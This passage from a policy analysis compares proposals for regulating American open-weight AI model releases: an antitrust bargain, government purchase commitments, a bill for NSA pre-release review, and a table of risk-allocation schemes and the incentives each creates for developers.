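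The Manhattan Institute proposes a bargain between the government and the leading American companies. Antitrust law would let the companies cooperate on safety and on preventing theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation.

A schedule would give developers less opportunity to wait for rivals, and independent evaluators would have less reason to favour low estimates. But the bargain also commits companies to more releases, which would speed up risk creep if evaluators only compared each model with existing ones. With a fixed ceiling, releases would stop when a model exceeded it.

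The institute accepts that these models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives but safe enough to publish, and thinks the range that meets both conditions may be narrow. That range would be wider if developers could make a model better at ordinary work without making it better at attacks, which Tencent's and Moonshot's changes are attempts to do. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material from training is cost-effective but can't eliminate the risk.

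Hedlin suggests an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to pay American developers for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. He thinks it would take tens of billions of dollars. The money could reward developers for keeping dangerous abilities out of a model, which the market may not do. But if the safety standard only required a model to be no more dangerous than existing ones, the government would be paying companies to match a level of risk that keeps rising.

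MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced in Congress in November 2026, that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Because it would see every covered model, it could keep a running total of their risk. But developers could deploy a model if the agency missed its deadline, so they might benefit from submitting many models at once.

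| Scheme | Splitting a release | Timing | If a rival publishes an equal model | If a developer outside the scheme publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling baseline with a limit of 1.5 | Turns a failing step of 2 into two passing steps of 1 | Rewards waiting | Own step falls to 0 | Everyone else can publish more dangerous models |
| Shapley share per release | E's bill rises from 2.28 to 2.90 | No reward for going first or last | E's bill falls to 1.45 | Part of the total goes unpaid, or others pay it |
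| Shapley share per developer | No effect, but merging companies pays | No reward for going first or last | E's bill falls to 1.45 | Part of the total goes unpaid, or others pay it |
| First-come budget | No gain | Rewards haste if risks add up | Own release uses no allowance | Less allowance remains for everyone else |
| Equal, tradable budget shares | No gain, but creating new companies pays | Rewards letting others use their allowance first | Own release uses no allowance | Less allowance remains for everyone else |
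| Comparison with no open releases | No effect | Rewards haste if a general ban is likely | No individual charge to change | The total rises, but nobody in particular pays |
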